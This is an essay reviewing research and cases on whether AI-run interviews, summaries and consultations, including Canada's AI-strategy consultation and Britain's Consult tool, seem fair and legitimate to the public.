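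Other critics object to treating endorsement as proof of good deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from their work that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate for people, because taking part still requires them to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. Using representatives would save people time, but they would have less experience of the process when judging it.

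### Liking the interviewer but preferring the questionnaire

People who have used AI interviewers have also rated them well. In a study by Wuttke and colleagues, Germans interviewed by an AI about migration rated it above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, clear, motivating, impartial and compassionate, though lower for compassion than for the other qualities. Fewer than 1% reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour. Most said the interview captured their views much better than the standard questionnaire they filled in afterwards.

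Yet many would rather have the questionnaire next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typing is hard work, and their replies became shorter after about ten exchanges. People who chose to speak strongly preferred the AI interview, but those who had to speak were less keen. Only 56% of people in voice interviews had no trouble giving answers, compared with 79% in typed ones. So people can think an AI interviewer is fair and still not want to repeat the interview. Organisers may gain more from letting people choose between speaking and typing than from making the interviewer seem warmer.

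### Why might participants be more forgiving?

Familiarity is one possible explanation, and the researchers behind the argument bot suggest that people may now treat AI as a normal part of being online. But general familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Germans who used AI more did not have higher expectations of AI-run discussions. Seeing a particular system do its job may matter more. In the loan experiment by Mok and colleagues, people rated the model and the analyst about equally until the first mistake. Experience can also make people less favorable, and Parisi and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm for their facilitators may be due to novelty.

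Selection could also explain much of the difference. In the German survey, the penalty was smaller among people who worried less about AI. If the people who take part are one point less worried than the public, the gap in expected quality falls from 0.29 to 0.15 without anyone changing their mind. The smaller gap is about 0.11 standard deviations, which is within the confidence interval from the argument-bot experiment. The experiment and the survey may therefore both be right, because they describe different groups of people. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" between those who are willing to join AI-run discussions and those who are not.

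Some people also drop out after they start. Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to interviews but analysed only 571. They lost about a quarter because they couldn't match interviews to survey answers, which probably had little to do with anyone's opinion of AI. Roughly 200 others did not complete the interview. If, hypothetically, the 571 gave an average rating of 5 out of 7 and those 200 would have given 3, the combined average would be about 4.5. Dropouts could therefore make a good result look better without accounting for all of it. In the charity experiments, the whole group was removed from the data if one person left.

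People who volunteer for a real consultation may also welcome facilitation that others would find intrusive, because they probably care about its subject. In the charity experiments, people who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer the round without a facilitator (a correlation of −0.32).

The comparisons also favour the AI. The charity experiments compared it with having no facilitator. The German interviews were compared with a questionnaire, and the Habermas Machine with amateur mediators. These comparisons don't test the second premise of the worry, that people would think a consultation less fair with AI than with a skilled human facilitator. The argument-bot experiment isolates the effect of the label, but only for a bot that posts three short messages.

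Jäske, Kulha and colleagues' *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* describes a Finnish experiment in spring 2026, in which about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers separately varied whether AI helped students learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their viewpoints. They measured trust, changes of opinion and the perceived quality of the discussion. The abstract gives no results, but the design could show whether students mind AI combining their views more than they mind learning from it, as the German survey suggests they would.

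## Can people feel heard by a machine, and does that make them accept the result?

A participant can find an AI interviewer polite and impartial and still doubt that anyone listened to them. If the relational account of voice is right, that doubt matters, because people want a sign that the authority considers them worth hearing. Psychologists have compared how well AI and humans make people feel heard, mostly in private exchanges about personal troubles. A team based mainly at MIT has since tested whether an AI interview makes people feel heard in a collective decision, and whether they then accept a result they dislike.

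### What does it mean to feel heard?

*Feeling heard* (Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg, 2023) describes the experience as a person's sense that a listener has received their words "with attention, empathy, respect, and in a spirit of mutual understanding". The paper divides this into five components. The speaker has voice, meaning the freedom to say what they want. The listener pays attention and shows empathy and respect. The two also have common ground, a sense that they understand each other.

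In surveys of 194 Dutch people and 1,000 Americans, answers about the five components correlated strongly enough to combine into a single score. The resulting eight-question scale predicted how people intended to behave in a conflict better than any related variable the researchers measured, such as how well the two people knew each other.

None of the five components of feeling heard requires the speaker to influence a decision. Roos and colleagues also limit their scale to conversations, and say that feeling heard by a government may be different. A consultation involves both a conversation and an institution, so someone could feel fully understood by the chatbot but think that the company behind it had no intention of listening.

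### Who wrote the reply, and who people think wrote it

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the quality of an AI's replies from people's reaction to being told who or what wrote them. The researchers asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Some received a reply from Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot, and others one of similar length from another person. The researchers then told each recipient that the reply came from AI or from a human, whether or not this was true.

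456 people rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The figures below are in points on a seven-point scale and come from cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reanalyzed the public data. The last column is the sum of the two effects.

| Rating | AI wrote the reply, not a human | The label named AI, not a human | Sum |
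|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

Adding them is reasonable because the label lowered ratings by about the same amount whether an AI or a human had written the reply. The sum therefore estimates how an honestly labelled AI compares with an honestly labelled human, and by that estimate people feel about equally heard by both.

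AI that is honestly labelled does better than human listeners on accuracy but worse on connection. If people want a say because it may get them a better result, they need accuracy from a listener, and AI does well. Connection probably matters more to people who want recognition.

The human writers were weak competition for the AI because they had no training, according to a news release from USC (2024), the researchers' university. Outside raters found that the AI gave more emotional support and held back on practical suggestions. That helps in a family crisis but may be less useful in a consultation, where a person who objects to a clause wants the objection recorded and acted on.

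### People choose a human and rate the AI higher

Participants in Yin and colleagues' experiment could not choose their responder. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four experiments, with 691 people in total, in which participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond to a situation and always got the responder they chose. They picked the human 57% to 62% of the time.

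The AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did in all three experiments that measured this separately. The gap was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies. It fell to 0.21 when the human replies came from trained crisis responders or had been rated highly empathetic in advance. The gap was 0.26 in the last experiment, where people wrote about their own lives instead of imagining a situation.

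These ratings are somewhat biased in the AI's favor, because people saw an AI reply only when they had asked for one. Anyone who always chose the human never rated the AI. The ratings therefore come only from people who were at least sometimes willing to use AI, on the occasions when they wanted it. A company that assigns everyone to an AI interviewer might not get such favorable ratings.

The experiments also offer evidence on whether a chatbot can convey respect. Although a chatbot can be courteous with almost no effort, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, and the more effort they perceived, the more heard they felt. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some may have answered as if the AI were a person. Even so, people seem to judge effort largely from the reply itself. They might judge differently in a consultation, where everyone knows that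 the same bot is talking to thousands of others.

### Less to fear from a machine

An AI label can also help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 American adults, on the support people receive after a minor unpleasant experience, such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when they thought the support came from AI, and they felt better as a result. This held whether the human alternative was a colleague or a stranger, and a further study found the same in real interactions. People also expected little empathy from AI, so it easily exceeded their expectations, and they then thought its support was more effective.

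In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 47% of 66 participants said they felt less pressure with the AI than they would have with a human researcher. But 38% leaned towards a human interviewer and only 20% towards the AI, with the rest in the middle. The study included no human interviews, so participants had to imagine one for comparison.

Lower fear of judgement could be valuable when the invented company consults people about its clause on reporting crimes. Someone might tell a machine about a relative's offence that they would hide from a facilitator and nine strangers at a table. But the company keeps the transcript, and an interviewer that doesn't judge helps little if the person fears what the company will do with it.

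### Has the label effect shrunk as people use AI more?

There is no good evidence that people's preference for human replies has changed. Perry and co-authors replicated the basic finding in 2025. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, people responded better to replies they believed came from a human, and would wait longer for one. Wenger and colleagues note that, in the same work, people found replies labelled as human less empathetic if they suspected AI had edited them. A company whose staff answer objections with AI-drafted letters could face the same suspicion. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which people preferred whichever therapy transcript they thought was human, even when the labels had been swapped.

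Other results look more hopeful. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that outside raters preferred the AI's replies even when they knew which ones were the AI's. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, replies honestly labelled as AI scored higher than human replies on making people feel heard, whereas in Yin and colleagues' earlier data they scored only as high.

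Better writing could explain that entire change. If the label still lowers AI's score by 0.68 points, AI's advantage in writing would only need to have grown from 0.57 to 0.94 points to put it 0.26 points ahead, as it was when people wrote about their own lives. Some growth is likely, because Bing Chat wrote the earlier replies and the more capable GPT-4o wrote the later ones. Only an experiment that repeats the same method with the same replies over several years could show whether the label's penalty is shrinking.

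In the USC study, people with positive attitudes to AI showed a smaller penalty, so the penalty might fade if attitudes improve. But greater use can raise expectations. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that their results depend on what people currently expect from AI. Once people take an empathetic chatbot for granted, it will no longer pleasantly surprise them.

### An interview, a display and a decision that always went the wrong way

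All these experiments ended after the conversation, without a decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) added one. They asked a politically balanced group of 181 Americans about three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones.

The researchers compared two ways of involving people. One was a 45-minute interview by voice, in which an AI asked about the person's life, work and views on the three topics. The other was a display of what interviewees had told the AI. Combining the two gave four groups:

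| | Saw the display | Did not see the display |
|---|---|---|
| **Had the interview** | 42 people | 48 people |
| **No interview** | 44 people | 47 people |

About a week after the interviews, everyone voted on each proposal. People in the display groups then saw a chart with a small figure for each interviewee. The figure's horizontal position showed how strongly a language model, after reading the transcript, predicted that the person would support the proposal. Its vertical position showed how relevant the person's experiences were. The model correctly predicted whether people would support or oppose a proposal 82% of the time.

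Participants had to open three profiles, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the range of support. They could read a short biography, hear recordings of the person's voice, and guess how that person would vote. On average they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes. Those who had done the interview could also inspect their own profile and dispute the model's prediction about them.

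Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them. To make this believable, the researchers chose which profiles each side saw. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw profiles whose predicted support averaged 41% and read that the proposal had failed. Opponents saw profiles averaging 63% and read that it had passed.

Finally, participants answered questions about the process. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who had neither the interview nor the display. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones.

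| Measure | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.29 (0.04 to 0.54) | +0.51 (0.25 to 0.76) | +0.60 |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 (0.41 to 1.01) | +0.19 (−0.11 to 0.50) | +0.37 |
| Understanding of the decisions | +0.77 (0.47 to 1.07) | +0.19 (−0.12 to 0.50) | +0.64 |
| Willingness to abide by them | +0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | +0.11 (−0.20 to 0.42) | +0.22 |

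The interview clearly made people feel more heard, but had no significant effect on the other three measures. The display increased trust and understanding much more than the interview did. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decisions, the measure closest to acceptance, fell just short of significance by the usual standard (p = 0.06).

Neither method persuaded people to switch sides. Those who saw the display said their views had shifted a little, but their ratings of the proposals barely changed. The display therefore seems to have increased people's trust in the decision without making them like it more.

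### Feeling heard and feeling that it counted

The researchers measured feeling heard with three statements, but people's answers to them were not very consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.55, where 0.7 is a common minimum). They suspect that one statement, about whether the proposals reflected people's own views, was badly worded. The other two are more informative when considered separately. The effects here are in points on a seven-point scale.

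| Statement | Display only | Interview only |
|---|---|---|
| "I felt heard during this process" | +0.11* | +1.99 |
| "I felt that my input was valuable in this process" | +0.98 | +0.63* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

An interview with a machine raised agreement that "I felt heard" by two points, a very large effect, but it did much less to convince people that their input was valuable. After seeing the display, people who had only voted thought their input was more valuable but did not feel more heard.

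Follow-up conversations with 22 participants help explain the difference. One person who had the interview but not the display felt heard by the interviewer, but others in that group called the process opaque and wondered if someone had rigged it. They wanted to know who had voted for what and how their answers had affected the result. One said they would believe the organisers had listened only if the vote went their way. Even some people who had seen their own profile in the display doubted that anyone else had opened it.

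So the AI interviewer can give people attention, but they look elsewhere for evidence that the attention led to anything. The organiser can provide that evidence by, for example, showing them how it used their input.

### Did the interview make losing hurt more?

The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not had the interview, but by only 0.18 among those who had. This difference, the interaction between the two methods, is −0.53 (90% confidence interval −0.95 to −0.11). Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse when the decision went against them. This would resemble the frustration effect, in which having a say makes a bad result harder to accept.

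People who had only the interview trusted the process slightly more than people who had neither (+0.19), and were slightly more willing to abide by the decisions (+0.11). These results show no sign that investment alone causes frustration, which would have lowered trust, but the confidence intervals do not rule out a small negative effect.

The same pattern appeared in how much people felt they had learned about the topics. The display raised this by 0.93 without the interview but by only 0.21 with it. Disappointment at losing a vote is unlikely to have stopped people from learning about topics such as the minimum wage. A simpler explanation is that the two effects overlap, because the interview had already made people think about the topics. The interview alone raised reported learning by 0.47, although the AI's role was to ask questions, not to teach.

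Overlap doesn't explain everything, because people who had both methods trusted the process less than those who saw only the display (0.37 versus 0.71). The published intervals and group sizes imply a 90% confidence interval of roughly −0.66 to −0.02 for the difference (−0.34), so the gap may be real. Investment could be the cause if it lowers trust only when people see their own story next to a decision that went the other way. But interviewees also saw a machine's summary of themselves and its guess about their vote, and one worried that AI might change their words. A bad summary could lower a person's trust even if they didn't feel invested.

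The researchers never measured investment, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The result for trust (p = 0.04) could also be due to chance. They tested the interaction on 18 broad measures, and about one of those would fall below p = 0.05 even if there were no real interactions.

### Who was in each group?

The interview results have a further weakness. Fulay and colleagues call their study a randomised experiment, but they recruited the interviewees first, invited them back a week later, and then recruited new people for the two groups without an interview. The interview groups therefore included only people who had finished a 45-minute conversation with an AI and chosen to return, while the other groups were not filtered in this way.

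People who dislike talking to machines could have dropped out of the interview groups but stayed in the others. The researchers adjusted for age, politics, initial opinions and several other things, but not for attitudes to AI, so some of the 0.51 rise in feeling heard could reflect who stayed rather than the effect of the interview. This is less of a concern for the main results for the display, provided the researchers assigned it at random within each type of recruit. It remains a concern for the interaction, which compares the display's effect on two groups that may have differed from the start.

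The study also had no human interviewers, so we don't know whether forty-five minutes of a person's attention would have made people feel more or less heard than the AI did. The comparison group had little chance to take part, so almost any form of involvement could have seemed better by comparison. People in that group voted, lost and read a brief justification of the result, and one said they really hadn't felt heard.

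### How much acceptance does feeling heard buy?

The study is too small to rule out that feeling heard increases acceptance. In the Swedish and Irish experiments, acceptance rose by about 0.4 points for each point of perceived fairness. If feeling heard had a similar effect, a rise of 0.51 standard deviations in feeling heard would increase willingness to abide by a decision by about 0.20. The study's estimate is 0.11, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.42, which is consistent with both that prediction and no effect.

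The study settles little when its figures are applied to the invented company. If acceptance among the 400 disappointed people roughly follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.11 standard deviations would win over at most about 18 of them. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 32 people to a gain of about 67. For the display, the central estimate is a gain of at most 54 people, with a range of about 6 to 100. The survey evidence suggested that using AI would lose the company about 12 people's acceptance. Letting people hear from those they disagree with might therefore win over several times as many people as using AI loses, but it might also win over fewer.

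These are also stated intentions about a decision that nobody would enforce. The researchers had fixed every result in advance, yet the display raised agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes" by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Participants heard real people describe real experiences and reasonably took this as evidence of an honest count. A company that had already written its clause could likewise choose which voices to play.

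## What happened when governments used AI to read public responses?

The Canadian government used AI to analyse public responses about its AI policy, and critics objected to almost every part of the process. Unlike researchers running an experiment, a government holding an open consultation cannot choose the participants or decide what to tell them, and critics can examine whatever it publishes.

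### How Canada analysed 64,600 answers

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, spent 30 days asking the public what should go into a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 individuals and organisations responded, the most in the department's history. Each answered about six of the 26 questions on average, giving over 64,600 answers in total. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports.

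ISED describes its method in the summary it published in February, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026):

1. SimpleSurvey, a commercial survey tool, picked out keywords, topics and sentiments.
2. An in-house system of language models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. ISED used four models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash.
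3. People reviewed the results at several stages and checked that the system put at least 90% of answers in the right category.
4. Staff used the system's output to draft the summary, paraphrasing some passages and copying others.

ISED analysed the task force's reports in the same way. It also consulted outside researchers, who suggested using those reports to help find important minority opinions among the public's answers. ISED says the system saved months of work.

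A 90% success rate could still leave about 6,460 answers in the wrong category. The rate is also hard to interpret because ISED did not explain how it defined success. In British tests of a similar task, two people or groups sorting the same replies fully agreed only 55% to 62% of the time. A 90% rate would therefore be remarkable if success meant exactly matching a human reviewer, but not if it meant choosing a category that a reviewer found acceptable.

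### Did the summary hide disagreement?

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, uploaded the 32 expert reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for their main themes and disagreements. He concludes in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the government softened the experts' advice. The experts said that Canada was good at research but bad at turning it into successful companies, and that it would lose influence if it moved slowly. They disagreed about regulation, which some wanted quickly and others feared would hold back Canadian firms. The government presented these warnings as a list of balanced priorities, and trust as something everyone agreed on.

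Geist asked the chatbots for disagreements. If ISED asked its models only for common themes, the difference in prompts alone could explain why its summary showed less disagreement. But people who looked at the reports themselves had similar impressions. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to ISED, found that the experts largely agreed on the problems but not on the solutions, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. Elena Yunusov, who runs the Human Feedback Foundation, told Digital Journal that many of the experts' more concrete ideas seemed to be missing from the summary.

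The disagreements were therefore probably real, but it is unclear whether the models or the officials played them down. Teresa Scassa, also a law professor at Ottawa, points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that people put a spin on things without AI. She worries more that a technical explanation of the method makes the result look objective, a concern Cohen and Kugelberg also had about the Habermas Machine.

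Scassa also traced one theme through the summary. In the early pages, respondents want "meaningful regulation" and strict rules for generative AI, with penalties for breaking them. In the conclusion, Scassa finds mostly softer measures such as certification, audits and AI literacy, and calls this a convenient consensus around what the government probably wanted anyway. The conclusion omits the penalties and the doubts about generative AI, and mentions strict liability laws only as a way to protect critical assets.

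The summary also gives no figures for how many people held each view. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, tried to supply some by searching the published responses for keywords. Its article *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that 35.6% of entries used language about economic benefits and 34.6% about the harms of AI. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%.

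The government's summary follows the order of the questionnaire, so a topic's position doesn't show how popular it was. This weakens BetaKit's suggestion that the government overstated the public's interest in productivity, which is based on AI adoption coming second in the summary. Keyword counts are also crude, because they include "ethical" whether the writer is worried about ethics or tired of hearing about it. One question also asked how to keep research "ethically grounded", which invites people to repeat the phrase. On the other hand, harms came up almost as often as economic benefits, even though seven questions were about commercialising AI or helping companies grow and only three were about safety and trust.

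Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, made the most detailed criticism of the method in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. Attard-Frost complains that ISED did not disclose its prompts, its criteria for sorting answers, how its human reviewers worked, which passages came directly from AI, or whether anyone used the responses to train a model. Respondents could not opt out of having AI process their answers. Three of the four models came from American companies, even though the strategy was meant to make Canada less dependent on foreign technology. Attard-Frost accepts automation in large consultations, but only if outsiders can check the work.

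They could check some of it because ISED had published the responses and the expert reports. Scassa credits ISED for this, since Geist could not have made the comparison otherwise. Publishing them exposed the government to criticism that a more secretive one would have avoided, so the number of complaints may be a poor measure of how bad a process was.

### Which complaints were about AI?

Many of the complaints had nothing to do with AI. The table shows which would still apply if officials had read every answer themselves.

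| Complaint | When critics raised it | Would it apply without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| One month was too short | October 2025 | Yes |
| The survey questions favoured economic benefits | October 2025 | Yes |
| The task force leaned towards industry | October 2025 | Yes |
| AI was assessing the answers instead of officials | January 2026 | No |
| ISED did not disclose its prompts or offer an opt-out from AI | February 2026 | No |
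| The summary gave no counts and smoothed over disagreements | February 2026 | Yes, though AI may have made it worse |

The first three come from an open letter that more than 160 organisations and experts signed, according to *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026) by ICLMG, a Canadian coalition that campaigns for civil liberties. The group behind the letter said it would boycott the consultation. Separately, Black academics protested that the task force had no Black members, and the government then added a Black law student.

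Karadeglija (2025), in *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*, reported that Solomon confirmed on 11 December that AI was sorting the responses. The consultation had closed six weeks earlier, so the boycott can't have been a reaction to his announcement. Some people may have guessed earlier, since *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* disclosed that the government had used Microsoft Copilot to summarise a 2024 consultation on AI in the public service. Scassa told Karadeglija that it would be surprising if the government were not using AI. Scassa thought finding themes and spotting letter-writing campaigns were valid uses, but warned that a model might treat polished industry submissions differently from emotional ones by people worried about their jobs.

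On 21 January 2026, the critics opened their own People's Consultation on AI. Their reasons included AI's role in reading the responses, the short deadline, the survey and the task force. They provided a guide for holding local discussions and accepted everything from neighbourhood meeting results to expert analysis. By the end of March they had sent 65 submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association, for instance, wanted mandatory human rights assessments for government AI systems.

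The boycott and the rival consultation show that some well-informed people thought the official process illegitimate, but they don't show what its 11,300 participants thought. The rival consultation received only 65 submissions, but one submission could represent a whole group, and the organisers had nothing like the government's reach, so the difference in numbers doesn't show that Canadians were happy with the official process.

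To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to tell a random half of participants that AI had read their answers and the other half that officials had, then survey both groups. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether AI added to the distrust in the Canadian case or gave people who were already angry one more thing to criticise. Fairness heuristic theory makes the second explanation plausible, because people who decided in October that the process was unfair would tend to interpret later news accordingly. Many Canadians also started out distrustful. BetaKit cites a 2025 poll in which 52% lacked confidence that federal oversight of AI would keep people safe.

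### Did the public's answers change the strategy?

The Canadian government released its strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, according to Legal 500. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from ISED, describes the plan as "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted" and cites the 11,000 submissions as evidence.

Parts of the strategy do match the input. Respondents wanted computing infrastructure under Canadian control, and this is one of the strategy's six pillars. Task force members wanted the government to be an early "anchor customer" for Canadian AI firms, and it has promised to be one. But the government had named sovereign infrastructure as a topic before anyone replied, and BetaKit noted that the summary's conclusions echoed what Solomon and the prime minister were already saying.

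A change that the government had not planned or did not want would be better evidence of influence, but there is little sign of one. Many respondents urged caution and thought generative AI was overhyped, whereas the strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034, according to ISED's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The government may have weighed these concerns and rejected them, or found that more people wanted faster adoption. The summary gives no counts, so respondents can't tell which.

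The most plausible sign that the responses had an effect is a consultation ISED opened on 23 July. Respondents had asked for clear disclosure of AI use, and the consultation covered how to help people recognise AI-generated content, know when they are dealing with an AI system and find out about its limitations. ISED also asked about tracking serious incidents and the activity of AI agents.

ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) gave people two months to respond instead of one, and a discussion paper on the five topics. This time, ISED warned people before they responded that AI tools might process their answers if there were many, but its notice did not name the tools or offer a way to opt out. ISED also told people not to include personal information and promised a report on what it heard. These changes address several of the earlier complaints, although the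 government did not say that the complaints had prompted them.

National Magazine's *Canada’s AI strategy* found experts still sceptical that the strategy would build public trust. One contributor to Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* wanted regulation to begin with public deliberation, perhaps through town hall meetings across the country. Deliberation would let people respond to each other, which neither online survey did.

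### How accurate is Britain's tool?

The British government has published much more about how well its own tool, Consult, works. Consult sorts written replies into themes that officials have approved. Its first live test was on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Experts checked the themes it assigned to each reply and corrected them where necessary.

The Incubator for AI measured the match with an F1 score, which penalises a tool both for missing themes and for adding wrong ones:

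F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. Suppose someone replies that treatments should cost less and that clinics need inspections, but Consult finds only the first theme. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and the F1 score is 0.67. The evaluators calculated an F1 score for each reply and averaged the scores.

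Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the results of both tests.

| Test | Responses | F1, Consult and people | F1, people and other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier evaluation) |
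| Water industry | Over 50,000 | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups of reviewers) | 0.74 |

By this measure, Consult's answers match people's answers about as well as people's answers match each other. The Scottish figure may overstate the agreement, because the reviewers saw Consult's answer first and typically spent only 23 seconds on each reply. At that speed, they might accept a theme they would not have chosen themselves.

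The government also advertises a less meaningful comparison from the water review. Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups of reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other, so the F1 scores are a fairer test.

In Scotland, Consult missed themes more often than it invented them. Reviewers added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times. Consult was especially bad at identifying arguments that did not fit its list of themes. Reviewers marked 793 replies as containing some "other" theme, while Consult marked 47. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added this label, they also removed Consult's label of "no reason given", so Consult had apparently missed a reason the person gave.

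Some of these corrections were mistakes, and reviewers later felt that the longer list of themes Consult had generated and then condensed covered most of the missing points. But the pattern still matters for perceived fairness, because unusual arguments are the most likely to be left out, and the people who made them could reasonably say that nobody had listened.

The evaluators were less worried about errors in individual replies, because officials mainly care about which themes are most common. On average, a theme moved by about one place in the rankings after people corrected Consult's work, although some moved by four or five. The evaluators give the example of a question whose top three themes they describe as unchanged. The same three themes did stay at the top, but the first two swapped places, which would have changed the answer for a minister who wanted to know the public's main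 concern. Consult counted 318 replies for one and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

Consult sorted the water responses in two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per reply, they would have checked about 3,400 replies, or 7% of the total. After the Scottish test, the UK government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they would still review the themes and how the tool had sorted replies into them. The water commission's team also read stakeholders' responses in detail. That is sensible for a long technical document from a water company, but members of the public might reasonably ask why their responses didn't get the same attention.

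Publishing these tests could help, since people's main doubt about robot judges was whether they would do the job properly. But it would not settle the argument in Canada, because the tests measure whether software puts replies under the right headings, while Geist and Scassa objected to what the government wrote afterwards. A department could sort every reply correctly and still write a misleading summary.

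### When the respondents are machines

AI can also submit responses to a consultation. In October 2023, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on plans for a "smokefree generation" and restrictions on disposable vapes. It judged 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) to be fraudulent. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath investigated the case for the journal *Tobacco Control*, using official reports and a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls it the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in such a consultation.

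The fake responses had no written comments. All but two answered only the same three multiple-choice questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the 27,921 responses it considered genuine, 79.6% supported them.

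The department discarded the fake responses, and the ban went ahead. It had noticed that they skipped through the form in a way that a person filling it in could not, and that many were duplicates sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. It refused to release the technical data, so Maani and Gilmore could not verify its judgement. They could not identify the sender either, though they note that tobacco companies have flooded earlier consultations with mass submissions.

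The study does not identify the technology the sender used, although newspapers blamed AI. A simple script can tick three boxes 90,000 times. Language models make the problem worse because they can write thousands of different comments, each with its own story and spelling mistakes. A summariser such as Consult would then find themes in the fake comments and count them with the rest. Maani told the Guardian that future campaigns may be harder to catch.

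Bot-written responses threaten perceived fairness even if officials read every response themselves. People who want a say because it might influence the decision lose most of that influence when bots outnumber them three to one. People who want their standing recognized are unlikely to get that from an official who can't tell them from a bot. The losing side also has a new reason to reject the result, since it can claim that the other side's support was fake.

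An organiser can also use the suspicion of bots to dismiss real people. After a European Union consultation on taxing vapes received 18,480 responses, the writer Rutger Bregman called the respondents corporate sock puppets. A columnist in The Critic replied that vapers had an obvious reason to object to a tax on vaping. If the respondents were real, they had taken the trouble to respond and were then described as fake.

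In the British case, about a fifth of the genuine respondents opposed the restrictions. The department, which wanted the restrictions, said most of the opposition was fake. Its reasons sound convincing, but nobody outside government could check the count, so those opponents have to take the department's word for it.

A stricter filter would catch more fakes but also reject more real people. Suppose the sender had used more convincing fakes, and the department's filter caught 95% of them while wrongly rejecting 2% of real people. About 4,500 fakes would get through and about 560 real people would be excluded. Support for the restrictions would appear to be 68% instead of 80%. The restrictions would still have majority support, but a closer result might be reversed. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos said that barriers such as identity checks also put off real participants as well as bots.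 Local councils and other small organisations may have no filter. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) reproduces a passage from the Mirror in which the researchers warn that these organisations could be at greater risk.

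## Can an AI company's own consultations make its rules legitimate?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all consulted people about their own rules. An AI company that does this picks the questions, often supplies the AI that handles the answers, and decides what to do with them. It has no electoral legitimacy, so it may gain more from a good consultation than a government would. People also have more reason to suspect it of running a bad one.

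| Process | Who took part | What AI or software did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Grouped people by their votes | A research model, and one principle in Claude's rules |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | About 1,500 people in four countries | Moderated small-group discussions | No rule that Meta has publicly tied to it |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Wrote the replies people ranked, stood in for the rules, proposed changes | Some parts of the Model Spec |
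| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Interviewed people and classified their answers | No named rule |
| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Staff and at least 16 outside commenters | Commented on drafts and wrote some first-draft text | The whole document |

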